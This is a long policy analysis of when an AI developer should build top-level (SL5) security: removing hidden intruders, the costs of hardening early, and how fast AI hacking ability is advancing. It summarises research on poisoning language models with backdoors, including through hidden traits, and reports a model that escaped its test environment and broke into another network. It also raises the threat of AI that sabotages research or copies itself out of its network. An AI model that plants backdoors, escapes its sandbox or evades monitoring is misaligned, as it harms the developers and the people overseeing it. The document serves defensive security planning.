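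Removal is difficult partly because the attackers keep several routes open and watch for signs that someone has noticed them. NSA, CISA and FBI found that attackers often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to watch for these signs. If a company closes one route before finding the others, it warns the attackers, who can then hide better. The agencies therefore suggest finding every route first and then closing them all at the same time, even though the attackers may keep copying data in the meantime.

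The size of the networks is another obstacle. To clear one carrier's network, investigators would probably have to examine tens of thousands of devices, and they know of few reliable traces to look for (CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows*). Carriers have also acquired old equipment through decades of buying other companies. AI developers are younger and have less old equipment to search, so the telecom cases probably overstate how hard it would be to clear an AI developer's network.

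Attackers whom the US government linked to Russia added malicious code to updates that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 for Orion, its network management program. Customers who installed the updates promptly, as security experts recommend, let the attackers into their networks. The public learned of the attack that December (HealthITSecurity's *DHS CISA Shares Remediation, Risk Guidance for SolarWinds Compromise*).

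From there, the attackers got past multi-factor login checks and into Microsoft cloud systems, according to *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Deleting Orion therefore wasn't enough. CISA told victims to rebuild devices and systems, and warned that they would have to disconnect from the internet for several days (CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders*). It then wanted them to spend 60 days on further checks and monitoring, because the attackers had shown "extreme patience", as Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal. Even organisations that had never used the affected versions could not assume they were safe (Industrial Cyber's *CISA releases Eviction Guidance for SolarWinds Orion, Microsoft Office365 users*).

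### Why the median detection time is misleading

The usual measure of how long intruders stay hidden is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

The two-week figure covers every kind of attacker, including ransomware gangs, whose victims soon find out because the gangs lock their files and demand money. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The figure for these workers is some of the little evidence on how long planted staff last. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program for network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days. Kutscher adds that BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard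 clean-ups.

Even the espionage figure leaves out intrusions that nobody has found. Suppose that spies break into 100 companies and investigators eventually discover 60 of the intrusions, half of them within 122 days. The published median would be 122 days, even though investigators found only 30 of the 100 intrusions that quickly and never found 40 of them. The best attackers are the most likely to be among those 40.

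A rise in the median time to detect an intrusion can be a sign of progress, because the median goes up when investigators get better at finding old intrusions. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase from 11 to 14 days largely to long intrusions, often through equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor.

Long intrusions are also harder to investigate because many companies delete their access logs after 90 days. A company that discovers an intrusion 400 days after it began has lost the logs from the first 310 days, including those showing how the attacker got in and much of what they took.

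### Tampering that later models inherit

An intruder at an AI developer can also alter the data or code used to train future models, then leave. The developer could replace every password and computer afterwards and still train its next model with the altered data or code.

An attacker might need only a small number of doctored documents to plant a backdoor in a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever their input contained a hidden cue. About the same number worked on a model with 13 billion weights as on one with 600 million, although the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much data. The result may not hold for leading models, which are far larger, or for the much more complex behaviours a spy would want.

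A tampered model can also affect its successors, because developers use their models to write code and generate training data, as Anthropic did with Model 2. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that one model could pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. Filtering the data did not prevent this. But it happened only when the two models started from the same or nearly the same weights, so a developer that trains a new model from scratch should be less exposed to it.

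Researchers have had some success detecting hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recovered hidden cues by getting models to repeat the doctored examples they had memorised.

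A developer has full access to its own weights and data, as the three successful teams did. But in both studies, researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and a state would work harder to hide it. A test that finds nothing should therefore reduce a developer's suspicion but not eliminate it.

If a test finds tampering, the developer has to return to a version of its data and code from before the intrusion. A company that trains a new model every four months would produce about three models during a 400-day intrusion. It won't know which of those models it can trust unless it has kept dated copies of its data and code that nobody can alter.

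### Upgrading the old network or building a clean one

A developer can reach SL5 by upgrading its existing network or by building a separate one and moving its most sensitive work there. Upgrading is cheaper and lets researchers keep their tools, but intruders who already have hidden access may keep it. A separate network starts without intruders unless the developer brings them in.

Many of the parts of SL5 that take a long time to put in place, such as the chips and shielded rooms, will be new in any case. But an earlier intrusion can carry over if the developer moves things from the old building into the new one.

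- Logins. The developer should issue new ones to everybody, since an attacker may hold copies of the old ones.
- Equipment. It should buy new machines through suppliers that it has checked, and not move old ones across to save money.
- Code. It should inspect the source code and build the programs afresh on clean machines. Copying finished programs could bring hidden changes with them.
- Data and models. Nobody can find tampering by reading through a model's weights. The developer should retrain important models from checked data where it can afford to, and treat the rest as suspect.

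No developer can do all of this perfectly. The models have to be carried over from the old network, and a full review of the code could take years. The developer has to concentrate on what would do the most damage, and the machines that hold the weights should come first. T-Mobile made a similar choice after Salt Typhoon when it removed all the routing equipment that faced another carrier's network but saw no reason to replace every router that the hackers had touched (The Washington Times (2025)).

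Leaving old connections in place can undermine a later security upgrade. A bipartisan report from the US House of Representatives found that three Chinese state-owned carriers, which regulators had pushed out of the country years earlier, had never removed their equipment or network links. The equipment and links may have helped keep Salt Typhoon's infrastructure running, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks*. A developer that keeps a convenient link between its old and new networks takes a similar risk.

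A developer has to start a clean network earlier than an upgrade because it needs extra time to check everything that moves in and then monitor the finished network before the weights arrive. Suppose a developer needs SL5 in January 2030 and building takes three years. It would have to start an upgrade by January 2027. If the checking and monitoring add nine months, it would have needed to start a clean network by April 2026. Some of the checking can happen during construction, but the monitoring has to wait until the network is finished, and CISA's 60 days suggest allowing at least two months for it.

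The developer also has to protect its plans for the new building, because an intruder who reads the company's email could learn the layout, the suppliers and the names of the people who will run it. The project therefore needs its own computers and accounts from the first day. A company can set these up in weeks.

### Investigating now or building now

To a large extent, these cases support looking for intruders now more than starting SL5 now. In their 2025 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI said they had not seen the attackers use any previously unknown flaw, and Cantwell complained about carriers that had left fixes uninstalled for seven years. Ordinary good practice would have closed those routes. SL5 also won't be available for at least two years, so until then a developer can only make entry harder by ordinary means and search for intruders.

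This example uses invented numbers to compare the options. Suppose that nobody is inside the developer's network today. Each year, a state without access has a 20% chance of gaining it. Starting the year after an intruder arrives, the developer has a 10% chance each year of finding and removing them. The new facility will be ready in three years. The last column assumes that the developer checks everything it moves into the facility, and that these checks stop nine out of ten intruders from following.

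| What the developer does | Chance of an intruder on moving day | Chance that one gets into the new facility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more until the facility is ready | 44% | 4% |
| Finishes the facility a year sooner | 34% | 3% |
| Investigates better, finding 50% a year | 28% | 3% |
| Tightens access, halving the chance of entry to 10% | 24% | 2% |
| Investigates better and tightens access | 16% | 2% |

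With these figures, either of the quick measures reduces the risk more than finishing a year sooner, and both take effect within months. Checking what moves in reduces it the most. A developer that did nothing except check would have a 4% chance of taking an intruder with it, compared with 16% for one that did everything else but didn't check.

Finishing the new facility sooner helps only if the network is clean today, because an intruder who is already inside can follow the developer into it. If there is an intruder today, the chance that one is present on moving day is 83% if the move happens in two years and 78% if it happens in three, because the extra year gives the developer another opportunity to find them.

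Investigation is also weakest against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. A developer might find half of the criminals in its network each year but hardly any of the best state spies. In that case, the third row would be no better than the first, and the developer would depend almost entirely on a clean move.

Some of the preparation for that move is cheap but has to be done in advance. A developer can start this month by keeping its logs for several years instead of 90 days, storing dated copies of its code and training data where nobody can change them, and recording where each machine came from. If it deletes its 2026 logs, it won't be able to use them in 2029 to find out who got in.

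## How AI changes attack and defence while security is being built

In the intruder example, a state had the same 20% chance of getting into the developer's network every year. AI will probably make attackers better during those three years. If that chance rose by half each year, to 30% and then 45%, the chance that an intruder would be in the network on moving day would be 64% instead of 44%.

A developer that starts a three-year programme in December 2026 has to plan for the attackers of 2029. It also has to guess what AI will be able to do for its security staff by then, because some of the work may become much cheaper.

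### How a security level goes out of date

RAND's lists of measures for each security level date from 2024. Each level is still meant to stop the same attackers, but the measures needed to stop them can change. If AI lets a criminal syndicate do what only state-backed groups could do in 2024, a network with every measure on RAND's SL3 list will no longer stop the syndicate, so it will no longer be at SL3.

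AI could also weaken the distinction between SL4 and SL5. Operations that only SL5 is meant to stop are rare partly because they need so much skilled labour. If AI does much of that labour, a state could routinely run operations that it now reserves for a few targets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals.

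AI helps less with the other things a state can do, such as recruiting an engineer or tampering with a shipment of servers, so weaker groups will catch up with states mostly in network attacks.

### How fast AI is getting better at attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that limit was 16 minutes.

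In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues (August 2026), mentions in passing a doubling time of about five months.

Newer models have beaten all of these estimates. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 would have grown to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, completed all six of AISI's tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking at the time. But AISI also found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were far above its trend, and it couldn't tell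 whether they marked the start of a faster trend. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the newest models begin to fail.

Over a three-year security programme, the tasks would become about 23 times as long with an eight-month doubling time, and about 150 times as long with a five-month one. The institute warns that its curve is not a prediction, and the exact figures aren't worth planning around. But even on the slowest estimate, a facility designed to stop today's attackers would face much more capable ones when it opened.

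Breaking into a company is much harder than completing short tasks, so the institute also builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. One of these, a weakly defended network of about 20 machines, would take an expert roughly 20 hours to get through. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

In December 2026 the institute reported on a harder network, with stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public couldn't simply ask them to do the same.

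In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, NCSC told all organisations to reconsider their risks. NCSC considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. Its advice is unchanged but more urgent. A leading AI developer should be harder to break into than a test network, but its security plan is just as likely to be out of date if it is based on what attackers could do in 2025.

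### How long an ability takes to spread

The strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse or ban users. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, follow some months behind. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Open-weight models' lag is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have before almost anyone can use a new ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also treats this lag as preparation time.

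| Who measured | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | GLM-5.3, as of October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The CAISI figure comes from matching GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Epoch AI's estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). On its index, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores rest on only a few tests.

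These estimates differ partly because people made them at different times. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, when the closed models it matched were four to five months old. By October those models were six to seven months old, and the gap will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

The gap also depends on which ability is measured. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a general measure in December. In hacking, open-weight models have caught up more in finding flaws than in exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws, but scored 54% to Mythos 5's 78% on a test of building attacks.

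Suppose a developer waits to invest in security until one of its own models shows a dangerous hacking ability. Outsiders will be able to download an equally capable model four to seven months after the developer releases its own. If the developer keeps its model internal for six months before release, it has 10 to 13 months of warning before outsiders have an equivalent. That is enough time to tighten contractors' access or replace old login systems, but reaching SL5 takes at least two years. For protections that take this long, the developer has to rely on a forecast or a much earlier sign of progress.

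The same figures also help a developer choose which attackers to plan for. If it finishes its facility in December 2029, it should expect ordinary criminals to have models about as good at hacking as the best public models were between May and August of that year.

This gap may give defenders less warning when the attacker is a state. A government can use closed models built by its own companies, and Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, put China's AI industry as a whole seven to eight months behind the American frontier. But a state that steals the newest weights catches up immediately, so weak security at one developer can shorten the warning for everyone else.

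### Attacks so far

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the first known large-scale espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). That month, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentioned an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, which may be the same incident. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

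During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems while their developers or outside testers were assessing their hacking abilities. Most used basic methods, such as exposed passwords (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Ordinary good practice would probably have kept those models out, but it might not have stopped the model that, in July, found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's network.

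In October, software makers had to rush to fix a wave of critical flaws before attackers could use them. The wave, known as "Black October", included PHP2Shell, which affected PHP, a programming language that many websites use. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, AI researcher Lambert (2026) described the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Reported hacks rose, and the work strained the specialists who respond to attacks.

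So far the damage has been smaller than many people feared. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but Martin reported in September that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. A few weeks before the October flaws, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Afterwards he mostly stood by this, though nervously. He expects AI to speed up the existing contest between attackers and defenders rather than transform it, and points out that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack.

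This offers an AI developer little reassurance, though, because GLM-5.3's weights had been public for less than three months when Lambert's article came out, and spies who had used AI to copy a model would try to keep the theft secret.

### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They had about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone else. According to eWeek, Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects. Once users have installed a fix for a flaw, neither criminals nor states can use that flaw against them.

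Companies may eventually patch their suppliers' software themselves instead of waiting for the suppliers to do it. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes networks in which AI agents find flaws in any program a company runs, including other firms' products, and write the fixes. A company that did this would be responsible for anything its fixes broke.

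AI can also watch a network more closely than people can. Suppose that, in the intruder example, AI also raises the developer's chance of finding an intruder from 10% to 30% in the second year and 50% in the third. The chance of an intruder on moving day then falls back from 64% to 47%.

Many experts nevertheless expect attackers to benefit sooner. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies have to test a fix in case it crashes their systems, and that installing it often means shutting something down. AI that writes the fix faster doesn't remove those steps. Attackers can study a published fix to work out what was wrong. That used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic found that the strongest models have largely removed this obstacle. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) then showed that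 an open-weight model could work out flaws in Firefox from their fixes before users had received them, for about $1,000 each time.

Nevo adds that defenders need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they can use a new tool on an important system. If a defender's tool fails, it may bring down the defender's own company, while an attacker can try again.

An AI developer has some advantages over most defenders. It can use its strongest models months before outsiders can, and its staff know how to work with them. Its own testing and approval processes are mostly what slow it down, and it can start to improve them now.

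### Doing first what AI won't speed up

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, suggests that companies start with the security work that AI won't speed up much and the work that will let AI do the rest.

Suppose that from January 2028 AI makes a job *s* times as fast as it is today. A developer that starts the job then, instead of in January 2027, misses a year's work but can make it up in 12/*s* months with AI. Waiting therefore delays the finish by three months if AI makes the job four times as fast, but by almost eleven months if AI makes it 10% faster. The speeds and lengths in the table are invented.

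| Job | Length at today's speed | Speed from January 2028 | Finished if started in January 2027 | Finished if started in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded building | 36 months | 1.1 times | October 2029 | September 2030 |
| Large-scale code repair | 24 months | 4 times | March 2028 | June 2028 |

The three-month delay to the code repair doesn't affect the overall schedule, because the building won't be ready until October 2029 anyway. If AI doesn't speed anything up, the building will take until the end of 2029, and a developer that starts repairing code in January 2028 will finish at the same time. The developer can therefore spend 2027 finding out how useful AI is for this work without making the facility late.

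AI that repairs code will arrive whatever the security team does, because companies are building better coding models for other reasons. The better control in Chronopoulos and colleagues' model also arrives regardless of what the security team does.

### Work that lets AI do the rest

Suppose that staff need two days to write a fix and another two to test and approve it. AI that wrote fixes instantly would cut the job from four days to two. If automated tests also cut the second step to half a day, the whole job would take half a day, an eighth of the original time. A developer that builds those tests in 2027 will therefore get much more out of the models of 2028.

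Defenders also need other preparation to make good use of AI. AI can't repair programs that nobody has listed, or search deleted logs for intruders. Formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program does what it should, requires someone to write down exactly what the program should do. Nevo wants government research to make this method usable by companies without specialist staff, and to develop ways of rewriting insecure code automatically. Both would help a developer with what may be billions of lines of code.

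The AI agents also need a secure place to work. An agent that can read and change all of a company's code would be a valuable target for spies. The incidents of summer 2026 also showed that agents sometimes go where their operators didn't intend. Nevo warns that relying on AI for defence could make software more vulnerable if someone has tampered with the AI. A developer should therefore limit what each agent can reach and have a separate system check its changes.

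| Work | How much AI is likely to speed it up | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a site, shielded construction | Little, because builders still have to do the physical work | Now |
| Special chips | Some of the design, but less of the manufacturing and testing | Now |
| Vetting staff | Little, because it takes interviews, legal authority and time | Now |
| Automated tests, lists of code and machines, long-term logs | Some, and AI needs them for other work | Now |
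| Secure workspace for AI agents | Some, and AI needs it for other work | Now |
| Fixing serious flaws that the company already knows about | A lot | Now, because attackers can use them today |
| Watching the network for intruders | A lot | Now with existing tools, then improve |
| Rewriting old code, formal verification | A lot | Small trials now, most of it later |

This sorting is a judgement and could be wrong. AI might speed up chip design more than expected, or speed up lawyers' approval of new vetting rules less than expected. Stein-Perlman says his own view of what to prioritise comes from impressions he formed in conversations with security people.

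Buildings should also hold up better than code repair as attackers improve. AI helps attackers most with work they can do through a network, and they can't reach a computer in a sealed room with no outside connection that way, however good their software becomes. Chips are a less certain case, because a developer often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip with a software update. The protection in a chip ordered in 2027 must withstand the much better flaw-finding models of 2030.

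### When waiting for AI goes wrong

Stein-Perlman presumes that AI will greatly speed up some security work before SL5 becomes necessary. If the speedup and the need for SL5 arrive at the same time, the rule works less well. A model that can repair a company's code in six months may also be able to do much of the company's AI research, so it would need SL5. The developer would then be holding that model on a network that still needed six months of repairs.

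The spread of open-weight models also limits how long the repairs can take. A developer's code includes a lot of open-source software, which outsiders can search for flaws as easily as the developer can. If the developer starts searching on the day it releases a model good enough to find them, it has four to seven months before anyone can download an equally capable one. Six months of repairs could finish anywhere from a month early to two months late. Starting while the model is still internal would give the developer a better chance of finishing in time, as long as its tests and approvals are ready by then.

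A developer can reduce both risks by using each new model for security work first. It could also use its existing models to repair the code around the weights first, and leave the rest of the company's software for later models.

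## What it costs to harden too early

In the *c*/(*c* + *k*) rule, *c* is the cost of each month that strong security is ready before anyone needs it. The worked example used an invented figure of $100 million. To estimate *c* better, a developer has to add up several costs, which begin at different times and fall on different people.

| Cost | During preparation | After activation | Who bears it |
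|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buildings, chips, setting up vetting | Guards, monitoring, upkeep | The developer and its investors, or taxpayers if the government pays |
| Slower research | Little | Most of it | The developer, and the public if safety research slows |
| Lost ground to competitors | A little, if money is short | Most of it | The developer, and everyone else if a less careful rival takes the lead |
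| Equipment built to the wrong specification | Nearly all of it | Repairs and rebuilding | Whoever paid for the equipment |
| Security staff taken from more urgent repairs | Most of it | Some | The developer, and customers whose data it holds |

### Money

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, so taxpayers would probably pay much of that.

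The industry as a whole could afford this. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, including spending on data centres and chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). If SL5 facilities cost $30 billion over three years, they would add $10 billion a year, or about 1.2% of that total.

A single company would find the same $10 billion a year harder to afford. It is about 7% of Meta's planned investment and 11% of SpaceX's. Four of the five companies already spent more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so they might have to borrow the money. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five.

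Nevo's figure doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of an ordinary data centre of the same size. A developer that would have built a data centre anyway should count only the added cost of security.

The cost of building too early also depends on whether the developer ever needs the facility. If it eventually does, it will have paid for extra interest and upkeep, and the equipment will have aged somewhat. At 5% a year, interest on $30 billion comes to $125 million for every month that the facility is ready too soon. If the developer never needs the facility, it loses everything it can't reuse or sell.

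A developer that hardens a facility too early could recover some of the cost by running ordinary work there until it needs the security. But ordinary software and outside connections would give intruders a way in, and the developer would have to check the whole facility again before moving a dangerous model there.

### Slower research

Researchers working under strict security would need approval to run many of their experiments or use a new tool. After a false alarm, they might have to wait for someone to unlock their workspace. They couldn't run some experiments at all, because the results would carry too much information about the weights out of the secure network. They would also see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with.

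Researchers might also lose much of the help they now get from the newest models, because a model the developer doesn't yet trust is itself a security risk. This loss would grow as models got better at research.

Protecting algorithmic secrets would restrict people more than protecting weights would, because secrets are in conversations, documents and people's heads. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out five levels of protection, matched to the same attackers as SL1 to SL5. They expect the rules to noticeably constrain work at level 3 and to reshape how the company works at levels 4 and 5.

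At level 4, researchers could no longer use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. They could work remotely only from approved locations and would face strict rules on foreign travel. At level 5, they couldn't work on the secrets remotely, and some might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would be especially difficult in AI research because people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

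A developer can avoid many of these restrictions by protecting its secrets less strictly than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2 because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

OpenAI's staff have experienced a mild version of this. While the company was developing its o1 model, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, and one source complained, "You either had everything or nothing". City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the rules frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI has since refined the system. These are anecdotes, and the rules were much looser than SL5.

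No one seems to have published a measurement of how much strict security slows AI research. Anthropic's trial of a restricted research environment could provide one.

In the early 1990s, direct security costs were typically 1–3% of operating costs for classified American defence programmes that the government acknowledged, and 3–10% for those whose existence it kept secret. These figures include expenses such as labour, equipment and facilities, but not delays, which can be severe. One contractor needed to move 170 employees who already had clearances to a new contract, and after six months only 32 had been through the process.

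Without a measurement, a developer can at least calculate how much extra computing it would need to make up for a given slowdown. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose research falls *m* months behind needs 2^(*m*/8) times as much computing to match the performance it would otherwise have reached.

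| Research slows by | Delay after two years | Computing needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 months | 1.2 times as much |
| 20% | 4.8 months | 1.5 times as much |
| 50% | 12 months | 2.8 times as much |

A developer that spends $20 billion a year on computing would need another $10 billion or so to make up for a 20% slowdown. Interest on a $30 billion facility is $1.5 billion a year. The table probably overstates the cost of the slowdown, because a developer also benefits from other people's published research, which its own security rules don't slow down. But even a third of that cost would be more than the interest on a facility built early.

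### Why safety research may suffer more

Strict security could slow safety research more than the research that makes models more capable. Nobody has a general theory for predicting how a powerful model will behave, so safety researchers mostly have to experiment on the most powerful models available. For example, they try different kinds of safety training or look for ways a model could get around the system that monitors it. This work requires many people with broad access to the newest models, which strict security takes away.

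A developer following the SL5 standard might automate a lot of its capabilities research while its interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, waited for approvals. Thiergart and colleagues put all work with direct access to the weights, including interpretability research, inside the most restricted part of the network, where their rule on testing and signing code applies. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves can take place in a less restricted area, without full human review of their code.

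However, training also needs direct access to the weights, so the strictest rules would apply to capabilities research too. Some of the security would also make models safer. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network.

Strict security rules can be justified even if safety research suffers, once a model that could cause extreme harm exists or is close. Slower research is then a small loss compared with letting a thief copy the model and remove its safety training. The case for imposing the rules years earlier is much weaker, because safety researchers would lose the same access and the security would protect much less.

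### Falling behind competitors

A 20% slowdown lasting two years would put a developer about five months behind where it would have been. That is roughly how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones, so a developer with a small lead could lose most of its commercial advantage. Nevo warns that if only one company invests heavily in security, it puts itself at a disadvantage, which is a reason for companies to act together.

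Customers may never notice a slowdown if rivals are equally slow or the developer is far ahead. When adding up *c*, the developer should therefore count the delay once and add only its consequences, such as lost sales or researchers who leave for a less restrictive employer.

If early hardening slows a careful developer's research so much that it falls behind a careless one, the public is also worse off. But weak security can erase a lead much faster than slow research can, because a rival that steals the newest weights catches up at once.

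### Building to the wrong specification

A developer that builds now has to follow a first draft. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026 and list many questions that they haven't settled, several of which affect what a developer should build:

- Shielding. They have not decided how much of the radio signal the equipment racks must block, or whether the weights need their own rack, room or building.
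- Accreditation. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify a building. If the government later insists on inspecting it, the building might fail.
- Training across several sites. Each secure area for weights has to be in a single facility, and large transfers between areas have to travel on encrypted drives. This might rule out training one model across several data centres, so a developer could end up with secure buildings that can't train its next model.

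The right design also depends on what the developer wants to protect. A building meant only to stop the theft of weights can follow fewer of the government's rules for secure rooms than one that must also protect secrets and prevent sabotage. A developer that changes its mind later may have to rebuild.

Experts disagree most about some of the most expensive measures. Some cybersecurity specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubted that shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential.

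GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986) found that the US armed services sometimes bought protection against leaking electronic signals without finding out whether they needed it. This protection cost an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The services also sometimes handled secret information without checking whether it needed the protection, so they could spend too much in some places and too little in others. In 1990 the Defense Department issued a directive that provided for an evaluation before such purchases.

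Building in extra protection early can make sense even when the specification is uncertain. Suppose full shielding would add $400 million to the cost of a new building but $2 billion to that of a finished one. A developer about to build should then include it if the chance of needing it is above 20%. Paying extra for features that may prove unnecessary is harder to justify for chips, which become outdated within a few years. Nevo would reduce the risk by first building small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones from scratch. Engineers would use them to find design problems before full-scale construction.

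### Neglecting more urgent repairs

The engineers who could plan an SL5 network are often the ones who could finish SL3. OpenAI and Anthropic both still seem to have SL3 work left, and Thiergart thought in 2025 that some other leading labs were much further behind.

Suppose a developer has 50 security engineers and needs 12 months to finish SL3. If it moves ten of them to SL5, which is still years away, the remaining 40 will need 15 months to finish SL3. If the chance that criminals or a disgruntled employee steal something valuable is 1% a month until then, the three-month delay adds about three percentage points to the risk of theft.

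In practice the conflict is smaller, because much of the work for SL5 requires different people. An architect who designs shielded rooms would not otherwise be repairing login systems. A developer can limit the damage by hiring new staff and contractors for the slow work and leaving its existing engineers on the urgent repairs.

Small companies don't have that choice. Chris Painter, policy director of the AI evaluation group METR, said in his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that some companies with fewer than 30 employees do research at the frontier. He recounted one person's fear of having to halt the work of a team of 30 and move everyone to security. This is a single second-hand report of what might happen, but it is plausible, because a job that needs 30 people takes 1% of the staff at a company of 3,000 and all of them at a company of 30.

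Early hardening could therefore push small developers to leave frontier research or join a larger company that already has a secure facility. Painter wants security researchers to make strong protection much cheaper for small teams. If they succeed, small companies will have another reason to wait.

### Whether preparation is nearly free

Nevo argues that developing the option of SL5 does not by itself slow AI progress. This is mostly right about research speed, because researchers can carry on as before while builders put up a shielded room or a chip maker designs new hardware. The delays begin when researchers have to work under the new rules.

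Preparation still uses money, scarce engineers and managers' time. The SL5 Task Force has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies. A year after the task force was founded, its standard was still a preliminary draft. Someone senior at each developer also has to choose sites, negotiate with chip makers and decide which researchers will need vetting. Executives who spend a day a week on this have less time for other work, including ordinary security.

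Some of the preparation also takes researchers' time. They have to answer questions about their private lives during vetting, help rebuild their tools and practise the new routines. If each researcher spends two days a month on this, the developer loses almost a tenth of its research time before activation. It can reduce this loss by starting with the people who will need the most access and having the rest practise later.

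Planning is the cheapest part of preparation. A few people can compare sites, write requirements and talk to suppliers for a tiny fraction of the cost of construction. Costs rise sharply when the developer signs contracts, so the stages of preparation need separate decisions.

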